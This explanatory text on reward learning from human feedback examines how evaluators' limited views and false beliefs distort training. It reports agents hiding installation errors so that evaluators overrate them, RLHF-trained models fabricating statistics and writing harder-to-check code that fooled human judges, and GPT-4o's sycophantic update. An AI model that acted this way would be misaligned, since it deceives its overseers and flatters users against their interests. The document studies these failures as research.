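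Suppose that CUDA installs successfully half the time and that she thinks a hidden failure is 50% likely when the log is silent. A hidden failure brings the total to $1 - 5 - 1 = -5$, and stopping after the driver is worth 1, so she values a silent log at $0.5 \times (-5) + 0.5 \times 1 = -2$. She values an admitted failure at its true value of −4. Hiding errors therefore has a true expected value of $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-5) = 3$, but she values it at $0.5 \times 11 + 0.5 \times (-2) = 4.5$. She values honest logging correctly at 3.5. RLHF selects the policy that hides errors because she overvalues it, which is an example of deceptive inflation.

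Now suppose the installation succeeds only one time in ten, and the user is so suspicious that she thinks a silent log hides a failure nine times in ten. The agent should stop after installing the driver, which is worth 1, but the silent log makes that choice look worth −4.4 to her. Trying the installation with full logging is worth −2.5, and she values it correctly. In this case of overjustification, RLHF selects an attempt that will probably fail, because an open failure looks better to her than silence.

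| Policy | Even odds, half suspicious: true value | Looks like | Poor odds, very suspicious: true value | Looks like |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Try CUDA, log everything | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.9 |

Lang and colleagues compare overjustification to a doctoral student who has one hour a week with an advisor and spends all of it going through last week's work. The advisor learns more about what the student did, but the two of them have no time left to discuss what to do next.

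A more suspicious user only partly solves the problem. If the installation is as likely to succeed as to fail, the user has to believe that more than five in six silent logs conceal a failure before honest logging looks better than hiding errors. If the installation succeeds less than a third of the time, RLHF won't select the policy that stops, however suspicious or trusting the user is. This is because stopping always leaves a silent log, while hiding errors leaves one only when the installation fails and gets credit when it succeeds.

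Lang and colleagues prove that one of the two failures must occur whenever RLHF selects a policy that is not truly best and the truly best policy doesn't look best to her. The argument is short. For any policy, the amount by which its appearance exceeds its true value equals its average overestimate minus its average underestimate:

$$J_{\text{obs}} - J = \bar E^+ - \bar E^-$$

The selected policy looks better than the best policy but is worth less, so its apparent value minus its true value is larger. Compared with the best policy, the observer either overestimates it more, which is deceptive inflation, or underestimates it less, which is overjustification.

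This happens only because the user is mistaken. If she knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly, appearance and true value would match. In the example with even odds, she would realize that an agent that always hides its errors leaves a silent log only after a failure. Hiding would then appear to be worth 3, and honest logging would look better.

Lang and colleagues also trained agents in these small environments, using feedback from a simulated person. Standard RLHF learned the bad policies that the theory predicts. When they gave the learning algorithm the person's beliefs, much as Lang and Forré later proposed, the agent found the best policy in three of four settings, though they attributed one of the three to luck. In the fourth, the setting with even odds, the agent still hid errors. A successful installation looks the same whether or not the agent suppressed error messages,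 so the algorithm cannot learn from the person's feedback that she has no special liking for the suppressed version. These toy problems, in which the person's beliefs are known exactly, show that the incentive exists but not how often it matters with real evaluators.

### More convincing without being more correct

Wen and colleagues tested real evaluators to find out whether ordinary RLHF, with no attempt to produce a misleading model, would make a language model better at its task or only better at convincing people.

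In one task the model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The researchers hired 35 native English speakers online, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, and gave them three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the other task the model wrote a program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether the program worked, and they could run it and write their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts. The researchers could check the verdicts against answers and thorough tests that other people had prepared without a time limit.

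Wen and colleagues trained one question-answering model on a reward learned from people's judgements of answers and arguments, and another on a reward learned from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the outputs of two models. They had too few human ratings of programs to learn a reward, so they rewarded a program for passing the two simplest tests, which were similar to those evaluators had relied on in a pilot study. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts (0.59) almost as strongly as those verdicts correlated with one another (0.63).

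Correctness barely improved after training, but approval rose. The table gives the results in per cent, with the change in approval in percentage points. The last column covers questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong outputs accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of arguments | +6.0 | 42.9 → 58.5 | 41.0 → 65.1 |
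| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 | 40.8 → 48.2 | 46.7 → 70.2 |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 | 31.3 → 45.7 | 29.6 → 47.9 |

The 58.5% is worse than chance, because the evaluators were choosing between two answers and a coin toss would be wrong about half the time. The evaluators who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so their mistakes didn't come from a lack of effort.

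Both the original and the trained model invented evidence for wrong answers, but the original model's evidence was sometimes nonsense. The original model might also begin by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were more consistent and their mistakes subtler. In one case, the trained model supported a wrong answer with made-up statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree.

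Similarly, the programs became harder to read, with fewer of the small helper functions that let a reader check one step at a time, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. Wrong programs from the original model typically failed an evaluator's first test. In the examples that Wen and colleagues examined, wrong programs from the trained model passed every test the evaluators wrote, usually three to five. One of these passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests, while the original model's wrong program for the same problem, which gave the evaluators less trouble, passed 58.3%.

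To test whether reinforcement learning makes models more persuasive whatever the reward, Wen and colleagues trained models on correctness itself. Those models became more accurate, and they misled people far less often when they were wrong. This suggests that the flawed reward caused the misleading behavior.

The study's setup limits how far its results generalize. Both models had about seven billion parameters, small even for 2024, and nobody rated outputs during training in the programming experiment. The evaluators also had limited time. They would surely have caught more errors with an afternoon for each program, although people who rate a model's answers in everyday use often spend less than three minutes on each.

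### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

A language model is sycophantic when it puts flattering or agreeing with its user ahead of the truth or her interests. Sycophancy is overfitting to approval. A user may reward it even when she sees the whole answer and understands what the model did, because she likes hearing that she is right.

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the earlier version the next day.

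OpenAI trains such models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. This is an early assessment, and OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the new signal. In some cases the model's memory of earlier conversations also made the problem worse. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback and too little to how people's use of the model changes over time.

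The checks before release had the same weakness as the reward, because both relied partly on users' approval. OpenAI let a small number of users try the new model, and they seemed to like it. The automated test results also looked good, but none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the positive response from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

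OpenAI's account gives no figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update, so readers can't tell from it how large the change was. It does show that a company with many other safeguards can miss such a change when users' approval suggests the update is an improvement.

### When conforming helps

Human approval can also be a better guide than a hand-written reward. In the 2017 work, OpenAI's researchers spent two hours writing a reward function for a simulated backflip. The resulting robot flipped less elegantly than one trained on about 900 human judgements, which took under an hour to collect. A backflip is easy to judge because everything that matters about it is visible in a video clip. On some other tasks, agents trained on feedback also did better than agents trained on the standard reward.

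Conforming to a prediction can help an agent coordinate with people. If a robot meets a co-worker in a corridor, passing on the left might save it one second. But she expects it to keep right, so nine times in ten she moves to the robot's left to make room. If getting in each other's way delays the robot by ten seconds, passing on the left loses it eight seconds on average. Keeping right is better only because she expects it, and her prediction is a good guide because the robot fulfils it. A bug in a program, by contrast, remains no matter how many evaluators accept the program.

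Gong and Zhang's argument that predictable agents keep people's trust is also convincing, if the trust is deserved. In Wen and colleagues' study, evaluators accepted more of the models' work after training, although it was hardly any better.

Conforming agents also make faults easier to notice. In the earlier invented example, a surprise meant only a 17% chance of a hack, because honest policies surprised the designer 20% of the time. If they surprised her only 2% of the time, the chance would be

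$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.8}{0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.95 \times 0.02} \approx 0.68$$

At that level she could reasonably stop the agent whenever it did something odd. But this works only as long as hacks still surprise her. Training an agent to be unsurprising may change its hacks along with its honest behaviour. If hacks also came to surprise her only 2% of the time, the chance of a hack after a surprise would still be 5%. So if the designer puts her expectations into the reward, she may no longer be able to use surprise as a warning.

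Conforming to the observer's expectations is a benefit when the available policies are otherwise about equally good, when her own actions depend on what she predicts, or when she can see enough to judge the result. It is a failure when the agent gives up part of the true objective to match a view that she would abandon if she knew more. A designer can look for such failures by showing some evaluators the whole run, giving them plenty of time, and checking whether their verdicts change. The co-worker would still want the robot to keep right, but the claw's evaluator would change her mind once she saw it from the side. Lang and colleagues mention a related idea of combining a few judgements based on full information, which take more effort to collect, with many that take less.

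Sycophancy is harder to test in this way. A user who learns that the model flatters everyone may be annoyed, or she may still enjoy the flattery. If she still enjoys it, whether the model has failed her depends on whether the true objective is what she likes or what is good for her, and learning more about the model's behaviour won't settle that.

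## How false beliefs enter expectations and feedback

An observer who is wrong about how the world works can give misleading feedback even if she watches the whole run, takes her time and dislikes flattery. The woman at the stairwell agreed with the robot about every reward, but she thought the dry floor was slippery, so she expected the robot to take the long route to the door instead of the short one along the edge. If someone asks her which route is better, she will pick the long one for the same reason.

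### A belief mistaken for a preference

Suppose a learning algorithm knows that she values reaching the door at 10, and has to work out from her comparisons how she feels about each step. Write $V_{R,T}$ for the expected total reward of a route under reward function $R$ and dynamics $T$. The algorithm assumes noisy rationality, so it takes the chance that she prefers the long route to be

$$P_{\text{assumed}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[V_{R,T}(\text{long}) - V_{R,T}(\text{short})]}}$$

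Here $T$ is the real dynamics. But she judges the routes by the dynamics she believes in, $T_H$, so the real chance is

$$P_{\text{actual}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[V_{R,T_H}(\text{long}) - V_{R,T_H}(\text{short})]}}$$

Shaheen and colleagues call the first version the matched-dynamics assumption, and point out that researchers often make it without recognizing that they have.

She believes the long route is worth 2 and the short one −4.6, a gap of 6.6. On a dry floor, if each step is worth $w$ to her, the short route is worth $10 + 4w$ and the long one $10 + 8w$, a gap of $4w$. To fit her answers, the algorithm has to set $4w = 6.6$, so $w$ comes out at about 1.65, when the true value is −1. The learned reward therefore treats every step as something she enjoys, and a robot trained on it would do best never to reach the door. Asking her for more comparisons would only increase confidence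 in this wrong estimate.

If the algorithm can also learn a penalty for walking near the edge, it may instead wrongly conclude that she dislikes edges. This does less harm here, since the robot wastes only four steps, but the robot will also avoid edges in buildings where she knows the floor is safe.

Some false beliefs hardly matter. If she thought the chance of a fall was one in a hundred, the short route would look worth 4.94 to her and she would still prefer it. The algorithm would estimate $w$ at about −0.74, which is somewhat off but has the right sign. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) reports a similar pattern for simulated people who underestimated how often their moves would go wrong. How much the false belief changed their behaviour predicted the error in the learned reward better than how wrong the belief was.

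### Preferences learned backwards

*What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (Gong and Zhang, 2020) describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors because they are too slippery. A user who doesn't know this gives it a low rating for skipping the living room, though it cleaned everything it could. She might also give a high rating to a robot stuck in the living room if she thinks it is designed to clean one room at a time.

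In their model, the user rates a run by how well it matches what she would expect, given her own reward and beliefs:

$$\text{rating} = \text{top rating} \times \left( \prod_{i=1}^{n} \pi_H(a_i \mid s_i) \right)^{1/n}$$

Here $\pi_H(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability of the robot's $i$-th action under the policy she expects. If the top rating is 5 and the robot takes two actions to which she gave probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, it gets $5 \times \sqrt{0.36} = 3$. On this account, a rating measures how expected the behaviour was, so any mistake in her expectation directly affects her feedback.

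GeReL is a method for estimating the user's reward and her beliefs together. It starts with rough probability distributions over both and draws many possible pairs from them. For each pair, it computes the ratings that such a user would give, then shifts the distributions towards the pairs that best fit her real ratings.

Gong and Zhang first tested this on simulated users in a 7 × 7 grid with one good corner and one bad one. Some users believed the robot's "up" and "down" actions were swapped. Others had all four directions mixed up. The table gives the distance between the learned rewards and the true ones, so lower is better.

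| Method | Up and down reversed | All directions mixed up |
|---|---|---|
| GeReL | 12.17 | 12.61 |
| Variant of SERD, which also learns the dynamics | 16.43 | 17.62 |
| GeReL, assuming correct beliefs | 26.72 | 23.96 |
| Maximum-entropy method, assuming correct beliefs | 23.32 | 28.02 |

When simulated users believed that up and down were reversed, both methods that assumed correct beliefs learned the opposite of what the users wanted. A user who wants the robot to go up expects it to press "down", and gives it a good rating when it does. The robot moves down, so the algorithm infers from the good rating that she wants it at the bottom. These errors are extreme. The simulated users also rated runs much as GeReL assumes people do, which gave GeReL an advantage.

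The researchers then tried the method on people. A robot had to fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain, and could use an umbrella at the risk of spilling. Half the participants saw a humanoid robot and half saw a wheeled one. The humanoid was designed to be less likely to spill, but before seeing any runs, participants thought it was more likely to (3.58 against 2.92 on a five-point scale). They also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83). From participants' ratings of seven runs, GeReL learned that they cared more about keeping the humanoid dry, while the version that assumed their beliefs were correct learned the opposite. The demonstration was small, with only 12 people in each group giving valid responses, and the reversal is in the difference between the groups, not in what any one person wanted.

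### A randomized trial of beliefs and feedback

These results depend on the claim that people's beliefs about the dynamics shape their feedback. Shaheen and colleagues tested this claim in a randomized trial, in which 211 participants helped an elf plan a route across a grid to a cookie without falling into holes. For each of 20 maps, Shaheen and colleagues computed routes for stable ground and for slippery ground. Routes on stable ground could follow the edges of the holes, but on slippery ground an elf beside a hole had a one in three chance of slipping towards it. The researchers used the same rewards as in the stairwell example: 10 for the cookie, −1 for each step and −100 for a hole.

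All participants had the same goal, and the researchers varied only what they believed about the ground. Each participant first got maps that showed either grass or ice, and rated how likely Elfie was to slip on a route beside the holes. Then came one of two instructions, chosen at random. The safe one described the ground as stable and cliff edges as completely safe. The other described extremely slippery tiles that sloped towards the cliffs. Both stated facts about the ground and gave no advice about routes, to make it less likely that participants would simply do as they were told. Participants then rated the risk again and gave feedback in three games:

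- In the comparison game, they chose between two routes, one planned for stable ground and one for slippery ground.
- In the correction game, they dragged points on a planned route to change it.
- In the intervention game, they placed up to five obstacles, each of which made Elfie plan again from that point.

The researchers scored the feedback by how close it was to the cautious routes for slippery ground and how far it was from the bolder routes for stable ground.

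The instruction could have changed feedback by changing what participants believed, or in some other way. A mediation analysis tries to separate the two. It estimates how much the instruction changed participants' rating of the risk, and how much that rating predicts feedback among participants who read the same instruction. Multiplying these two estimates gives the indirect effect, which is the part of the instruction's effect that runs through belief. The rest is the direct effect. The table shows the effects of the safe instruction compared with the slippery one, in standard deviations, with 95% intervals for the indirect effects.

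| | Grass maps | Ice maps |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction on perceived risk | −1.33 | −0.92 |
| Perceived risk on cautious feedback | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Indirect effect on cautious feedback | −0.59 (−0.92 to −0.29) | −0.33 (−0.55 to −0.15) |
| Direct effect on cautious feedback | −0.48 | −0.66 |

The indirect effect, averaged over both kinds of map, was −0.46, with an interval from −0.65 to −0.28. It made up a little over half of the total effect on grass and a third on ice. The direct effect may come from participants who took the instruction as a hint about what to choose, or from beliefs that a single five-point question did not capture. The evidence for the second step, from belief to feedback, is also weaker than for the first, because the researchers assigned the instructions at random but could not assign beliefs. Something else, such as how carefully a participant read, may have affected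 both belief and feedback.

They found no significant difference between the three games, so a designer who suspects that people misunderstand the dynamics probably can't solve the problem by asking for corrections instead of comparisons. They also found no significant difference between grass and ice, though the interval for that difference, −0.64 to 0.10, includes fairly large differences.

Of the participants, 97% were from Arizona State University and 81% were undergraduates, and their average age was 20. The two instructions were far more extreme than most real misunderstandings, such as a driver's slightly wrong idea of how a car brakes on sleet. Participants never saw Elfie carry out a plan. Seeing her walk safely along an edge might have corrected a false belief, although Shaheen and colleagues note that a cautious user may never let the agent try the action that would disprove the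 user's belief. Nobody trained an agent on the feedback. The trial shows that false beliefs can enter feedback, but the evidence that such feedback leads to a wrong reward comes from simulations and from studies as small as the one with the coffee robot.

### Beliefs about the agent's ability

A person can give misleading feedback if she misjudges an agent's abilities, even when she fully understands its environment. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (Dandekar, Deshmukh et al., 2025) describes a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a longer road away from it. Someone who watches a clip of the car driving safely along the cliff may prefer that clip because she assumes the trained car will drive just as well. If it drives slightly worse, training it on her preference may lead it to drive off the cliff.

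As an invented example, suppose the safe road is worth 6, and the cliff road is worth 10 if the car doesn't crash and −50 if it does. If $p$ is the chance of a crash, the cliff road is worth $10 - 60p$ on average. She should prefer the cliff road if the trained car will crash on fewer than one in 15 trips. If she believes this but the car will crash on one in five, she is recommending a road worth −2 over one worth 6.

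To capture such judgements, they replace the total reward of a clip with a sum of advantages:

$$A^{\pi_b}(s,a) = Q^{\pi_b}(s,a) - V^{\pi_b}(s)$$

Here $\pi_b$ is the policy she believes the agent will follow after training. $V^{\pi_b}(s)$ is the expected reward from following $\pi_b$ from state $s$ onwards, and $Q^{\pi_b}(s,a)$ is the expected reward from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following $\pi_b$. A clip scores well if its actions improve on what she thinks the agent would otherwise do. Her feedback therefore depends on events that the clip doesn't show.

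Dandekar and colleagues prove a limit on the harm from a false belief in small tasks where people answer without noise. If a person's estimate of one action's value is off by $\delta$ from the most useful belief they could hold, the trained agent loses at most $\delta/(1-\gamma)$. With a discount factor $\gamma$ of 0.9, that is ten times the person's error. The loss comes near this limit only if the agent spends nearly all its time in the state the person misjudges.

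They also simulated agents that had to cross a grid beside a cliff and made some of their moves at random. The simulated person giving feedback assumed a rate of random moves that could be wrong. The table shows the average reward after training.

| Random moves the person assumes | Agent makes none | 10% | 30% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 10% | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
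| 30% | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 50% | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

A correct assumption gave the best result in three of the four columns. The exception is the agent that moved at random 10% of the time, which did better when the person assumed it never moved at random. In this grid, underrating a good agent did more damage than overrating a bad one, even though the cliff makes the second mistake look worse. Underrating a flawless agent lowered the result by up to 6.2 points, while assuming that the clumsiest agent was flawless lowered it by only 1.1.

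To test whether people hold such beliefs, the researchers recruited 259 participants to compare pairs of videos of a simulated self-driving car. Both videos in each pair showed legal driving, but one was faster and the other more cautious. Beforehand, one group saw the car drive well, another saw it drift across lanes and crash, and a third saw no video. People who had seen the crash preferred cautious driving more often than those who had seen good driving (p = 0.015), though the effect was small. The third group didn't differ significantly from either. After attention checks, the analysis included 46 people in each group and only the answers they gave with extreme confidence, so the result applies to attentive people who felt sure of their answers.

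The researchers suggest showing people recent runs of the agent before asking for feedback. They warn that the runs must be representative, because a designer could get the answers she wants by showing only runs without crashes.

### Why behaviour alone can't reveal the goal

In all these cases, the same behavior can have several explanations. A person who steers a robot away from an edge may dislike edges, fear a slippery floor or distrust the robot. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that a learner cannot determine which explanation is correct, however long it watches her, unless it assumes something about her in advance.

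They call everything that turns a person's goal into actions her planner, $p$. It includes her beliefs, her biases and her skill. If her reward function is $R$, her policy is

$$\pi = p(R)$$

A learner can observe a person's policy $\pi$ but wants to know her reward function $R$. If it already knows $\pi$ completely, it can predict what she would do in every situation, so observing her further can add nothing.

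The next step is that every possible goal fits. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that produces her behaviour, if only one that ignores the goal and always outputs $\pi$. The woman at the stairwell might fit any of these descriptions:

| Her goal | How she chooses |
|---|---|
| Reach the door quickly without falling | Plans well, but believes the floor is slippery |
| Take many steps on the way to the door | Plans well, and knows the floor is dry |
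| None | Picks the long route whatever she wants |
| Reach the door slowly, or fall | Believes the floor is slippery, and always does what is worst for her goal |

Most people would dismiss the last two explanations as absurd, but making a computer prefer simple explanations would not rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the goal. Any such program can also be used to compute $\pi$, so it can't be much shorter than a program for $\pi$ alone. The explanation in which she has no goal needs almost nothing beyond $\pi$, so it is among the simplest. The explanation in which she wants the opposite and always chooses badly is about as long as the true one, since it only adds two minus signs.

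They also conjecture that the true explanation is probably longer than the absurd ones, because it has to specify exactly how strong each of her biases is. All their claims about length depend on using a reasonable programming language. But the pair with the minus signs is enough to make simplicity an inadequate guide, because the learner can't tell a goal from its opposite.

They conclude that a learner needs assumptions it can't get from observation about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They call these normative assumptions. People make such assumptions about each other all the time and often agree. In one example, Alice holds a strong poker hand, Bob bets confidently, and she stays in. She may want his money and be judging by the cards, or she may want to let him win and be judging by his confidence. An observer who knew how she made the decision could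 tell which, but her action alone fits both explanations.

The argument matters less for an agent that only wants to match an observer's expectation. Every row of the table predicts the long route, so the agent doesn't need to know which row is true. A surrogate reward can therefore stand in for the observer's goals and beliefs without separating them. But an agent does need to separate them to give her what she would want if she knew the floor was dry.

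### Assumptions that narrow the choice

Gong and Zhang reply that the impossibility result applies only when the person's way of reasoning is unknown. If the learner assumes that she plans sensibly given her beliefs about the dynamics, it has to find only her reward and those beliefs. Watching her in other places can help. For example, if she chooses the shorter of two corridors where there is no stairwell nearby, the learner can rule out a love of long walks.

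They concede that some ambiguity remains. At the stairwell, the short route is worth −4.6 whether she expects a one in ten chance of a fall valued at −100 or a one in five chance of a fall valued at −47. To separate her belief about the risk from her dislike of falling, the learner would need to see choices for which these two explanations predict different actions.

Another approach is to write particular biases into the model. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) modeled false beliefs and hyperbolic discounting, a tendency to overvalue rewards that come soon. In the simplest version, a reward $d$ days away counts for $1/(1+d)$ of its value. A person who discounts this way takes $100 now over $110 tomorrow, but prefers $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30.

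In one example, someone eats at a donut shop on two occasions and at a vegetarian café on a third. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that she prefers donuts. The researchers' model assigns a 59% probability to her preferring the café but giving in to temptation when she passes the donuts. It can also allow for her having set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed. When the researchers asked 120 people to explain similar behaviour by someone whose knowledge was not in doubt, the participants rated explanations about temptation highest. This supports the model as an account of how people judge each other, but it doesn't prove that those judgements are right. The method is also limited to finding biases that someone thought to include.

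Rohin Shah said on the podcast AXRP (2020) that he and his colleagues tried to learn the biases from data because specifying all of them by hand seemed too hard. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) describes their attempt, in which a neural network learns to imitate how a person plans. As the impossibility result would suggest, the approach still needs an assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann, who call it a promising first try, say the assumption can be either that the person's planning is close to noisy rationality or that the learner can first study her on tasks where it knows the goal. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (2018) applies the second idea to people's beliefs about how their actions change the world. In its simulations, a standard method failed to learn the right rewards from users with false beliefs, but succeeded once it had a model of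 those beliefs.

Systematic bias can even help a learner that models it correctly, according to work by Chan, Critch and Dragan from 2021 that Dandekar and colleagues cite. In the stairwell example, a woman who knows that the floor is dry takes the short route however much she dreads falling, so the learner can't infer the strength of her dread from her choice. If she wrongly believes that she has a one in ten chance of falling, she takes the long route only if her penalty for a fall is more than 34. A learner that knows about her mistake can therefore learn something about how much she wants to avoid falling, which it couldn't have learned from the choice of someone better informed. A learner that doesn't know about the mistake concludes instead that she likes walking.

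### Modelling what the evaluator believes

Lang and Forré set out what such a learner would have to know when a person rates an agent's behaviour. They assume that she thinks in terms of features, such as whether a robot grasped an object, which seems more realistic than the probabilities over whole sequences of states in Lang's earlier work on partial observation. Their human belief model contains a list of features and two sets of numbers. The first, $\lambda_\omega(\xi)$, says how strongly each feature $\omega$ is really present in a trajectory $\xi$. The second, $\epsilon_\omega(o)$, says how strongly she believes it is present when she sees observation $o$. If she gives each feature a value $R_\omega$, the true value of the trajectory and the rating she gives are

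$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\, R_\omega, \qquad G_{\text{obs}}(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\, R_\omega$$

The designers know everything in the model except the values $R_\omega$, which they work out from her ratings.

Suppose the evaluator watching the robot hand that moved in front of the camera cares about grasping and smooth movement. She gives 8 to a clip in which she believes she sees both, and 2 to one in which she sees only smooth movement, so smooth movement is worth 2 to her and grasping is worth 6. If the hand in the first clip actually moved smoothly in front of the object without grasping it, the clip's true value is 2, and the agent can learn that from her mistaken 8.

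If she had rated only the first clip, the designers would know that the two features are worth 8 together, but not how much each is worth, so a jerky grasp could have any value. This ambiguity is harmful because grasping and smooth movement don't always go together in real runs. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when no harmful ambiguity remains. For instance, a model is complete if the combinations of features she believes she sees can be added and scaled to produce every combination that can really occur.

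In practice nobody has a list of the features an evaluator uses, so designers can instead use a model that covers the true one. A covering model may use different features, but for any values she might hold, it must be able to reproduce both her ratings and the true value of every trajectory. Suppose she thinks of "a firm grip", while the designers' model has "fingers touch the object" and "object moves with the hand". If her idea of grip is an equal mix of the two, a value of 6 for grip becomes 3 for each. The translation must also work for her false beliefs, so when she wrongly sees a firm grip, the model must include that mistake. If a covering model is also complete, it recovers the same true values as the true model.

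These two requirements are in tension. A model with more features is more likely to cover what the evaluator has in mind, but she then has to rate a wider variety of clips before the designers can determine each feature's value. In a preliminary proposal, Lang and Forré suggest building covering models from the internal representations of large AI models, from which researchers can already extract many features that people understand. Those representations would need to capture what the evaluator wrongly believes she saw, as well as what the robot did.

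## Scoring expectedness and weighing it against reward

An agent that only needs to act roughly as a person expects doesn't have to separate that person's goals from their false beliefs. It needs a score for how explicable each behaviour is, and a rule for how much stated reward to give up for a more explicable one.

### Explicable, predictable and legible motion

Explicability is easy to confuse with predictability and legibility. Chakraborti and colleagues distinguish the three by what the observer is trying to work out. If she knows the agent's goal, its behaviour is explicable when it is close to what she expects. It is predictable when, after seeing the agent start, she has to consider only a few ways it might finish. If she doesn't know the goal, behaviour is legible when it reveals the goal to her.

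Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, describe a robot hand reaching for a green object close to a red one. The obvious motion, straight towards the green object, is explicable, but it isn't very legible because for much of the way the hand could be reaching for either object. If the hand first swings outwards, away from the red object, an observer can tell sooner which one it is reaching for, though she wouldn't have expected that path.

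Adding a vase in front of the green object illustrates predictability in the same scene. The hand can pass the vase equally well on the left or the right, and both paths are explicable. Moving left at once is predictable, but if the hand heads for the middle of the vase and turns at the last moment, the observer can't tell until then which side it will pass.

The terms vary between research groups. Dragan and Srinivasa call motion "predictable" if it matches what the observer expects, while Chakraborti and colleagues would call the same motion "explicable". In *Explainable Human-AI Interaction*, Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) extend "legibility" from the agent's goal to anything about the agent that the observer is unsure of, such as which actions it can take.

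An agent can't simply maximize legibility and hope to be explicable as well. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, found that revealing the goal and matching the expectation can conflict. In the 2014 paper's model, the observer judges each possible goal by how large a detour the hand would have made if that were its goal. With no reason to favour either object beforehand,

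$$P(G \mid \text{path so far}) \propto e^{-(\text{cost so far} \,+\, \text{cheapest way on to } G \,-\, \text{cheapest whole way to } G)}$$

Suppose the lowest path cost to either object is 4. Halfway through the straight reach, the path has a cost of 2, and finishing it would add 2 for the green object or 2.5 for the red one. The detours are 0 and 0.5, so the observer gives green a 62% chance. With the outward swing, the cost so far is 3, and finishing would add 2 for green or 4 for red. The detours are 1 and 3, and green's chance rises to 88%. If the hand swings so far out that the detours are 12 and 18, the formula gives green a 99.8% chance, although a real observer would probably think the robot was broken. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore let the robot increase legibility only until the cost of its path reaches a limit.

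Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues (2020) tested this in *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* by showing people a simulated office robot that might be fetching coffee, collecting mail or doing something else. One group saw the robot take an odd path that ruled out the mail. By the older definition, this path clearly revealed that the robot was fetching coffee, but 27 of 30 people thought it was doing something else. Of 31 people who saw an ordinary path to the coffee, 28 named the goal correctly. So a path usually has to be fairly explicable to be legible.

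A robot also can't assume everyone expects it to reach in a straight line. Dragan and Srinivasa showed 432 people videos of a moving dot, a human arm and a two-armed robot called HERB. They report that the straight reach matched expectations better than the outward swing for the dot and the human arm, but not for HERB. They then asked five other people to describe how HERB would reach, and got five different answers. One person expected it to move one joint at a time, and another thought it would push against the second object for support.

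### Distance from the expected plan

One way to score explicability is to compare the agent's plan with the plan the observer expects. Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016) do this in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* for tasks in which each action has only one possible outcome, so a plan is a list of actions. They specify the observer's model of the agent, including which actions she thinks it can take and what she thinks each one costs. The expected plans are those with the lowest total cost under that model, and they compare the agent's plan with the closest of these.

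They measure the gap in three ways. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of actions in the two plans, the action distance is

$$\delta_A = 1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

The action distance is 0 if the two plans use the same actions and 1 if they have none in common. The causal-link distance applies the same formula to links between actions, in which one action brings about something the next one needs. The state-sequence distance compares the situations the two plans pass through, step by step.

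Scoring expectedness takes more than one measure because each misses something. Suppose a driver expects a car changing lanes to turn on its indicator and then move across in three small steps, but an autonomous car makes the three moves first and then turns on its indicator. Both plans contain the same actions, so the action distance is 0. The state-sequence distance compares two facts after each step: the car's position and whether its indicator is on. The plans differ on both facts after each of the first three steps and agree on both after the fourth, so the distance is $(1 + 1 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.75$.

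Kulkarni and colleagues used people's judgements to determine how much each distance matters. Twenty licensed drivers watched simulated plans and marked each action as explicable or not. Each plan's score was the share of its actions marked explicable. The researchers then trained a regression model to predict this score from the three distances. It explained 90% of the variation in the car task and 75% in a task with a delivery robot. The training sets were small, with 159 scored examples for the car and 40 for the robot, so the close fit may not carry over to other plans.

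The researchers based the expected plan in the car task on majority opinion. They asked the same 20 drivers eight questions about how an autonomous car should behave. All 20 wanted it to signal before changing lanes, but they disagreed about when it should move over for a parked emergency vehicle, and the researchers left that question out. Chakraborti and colleagues question how useful such crowd models are for predicting what a particular person expects.

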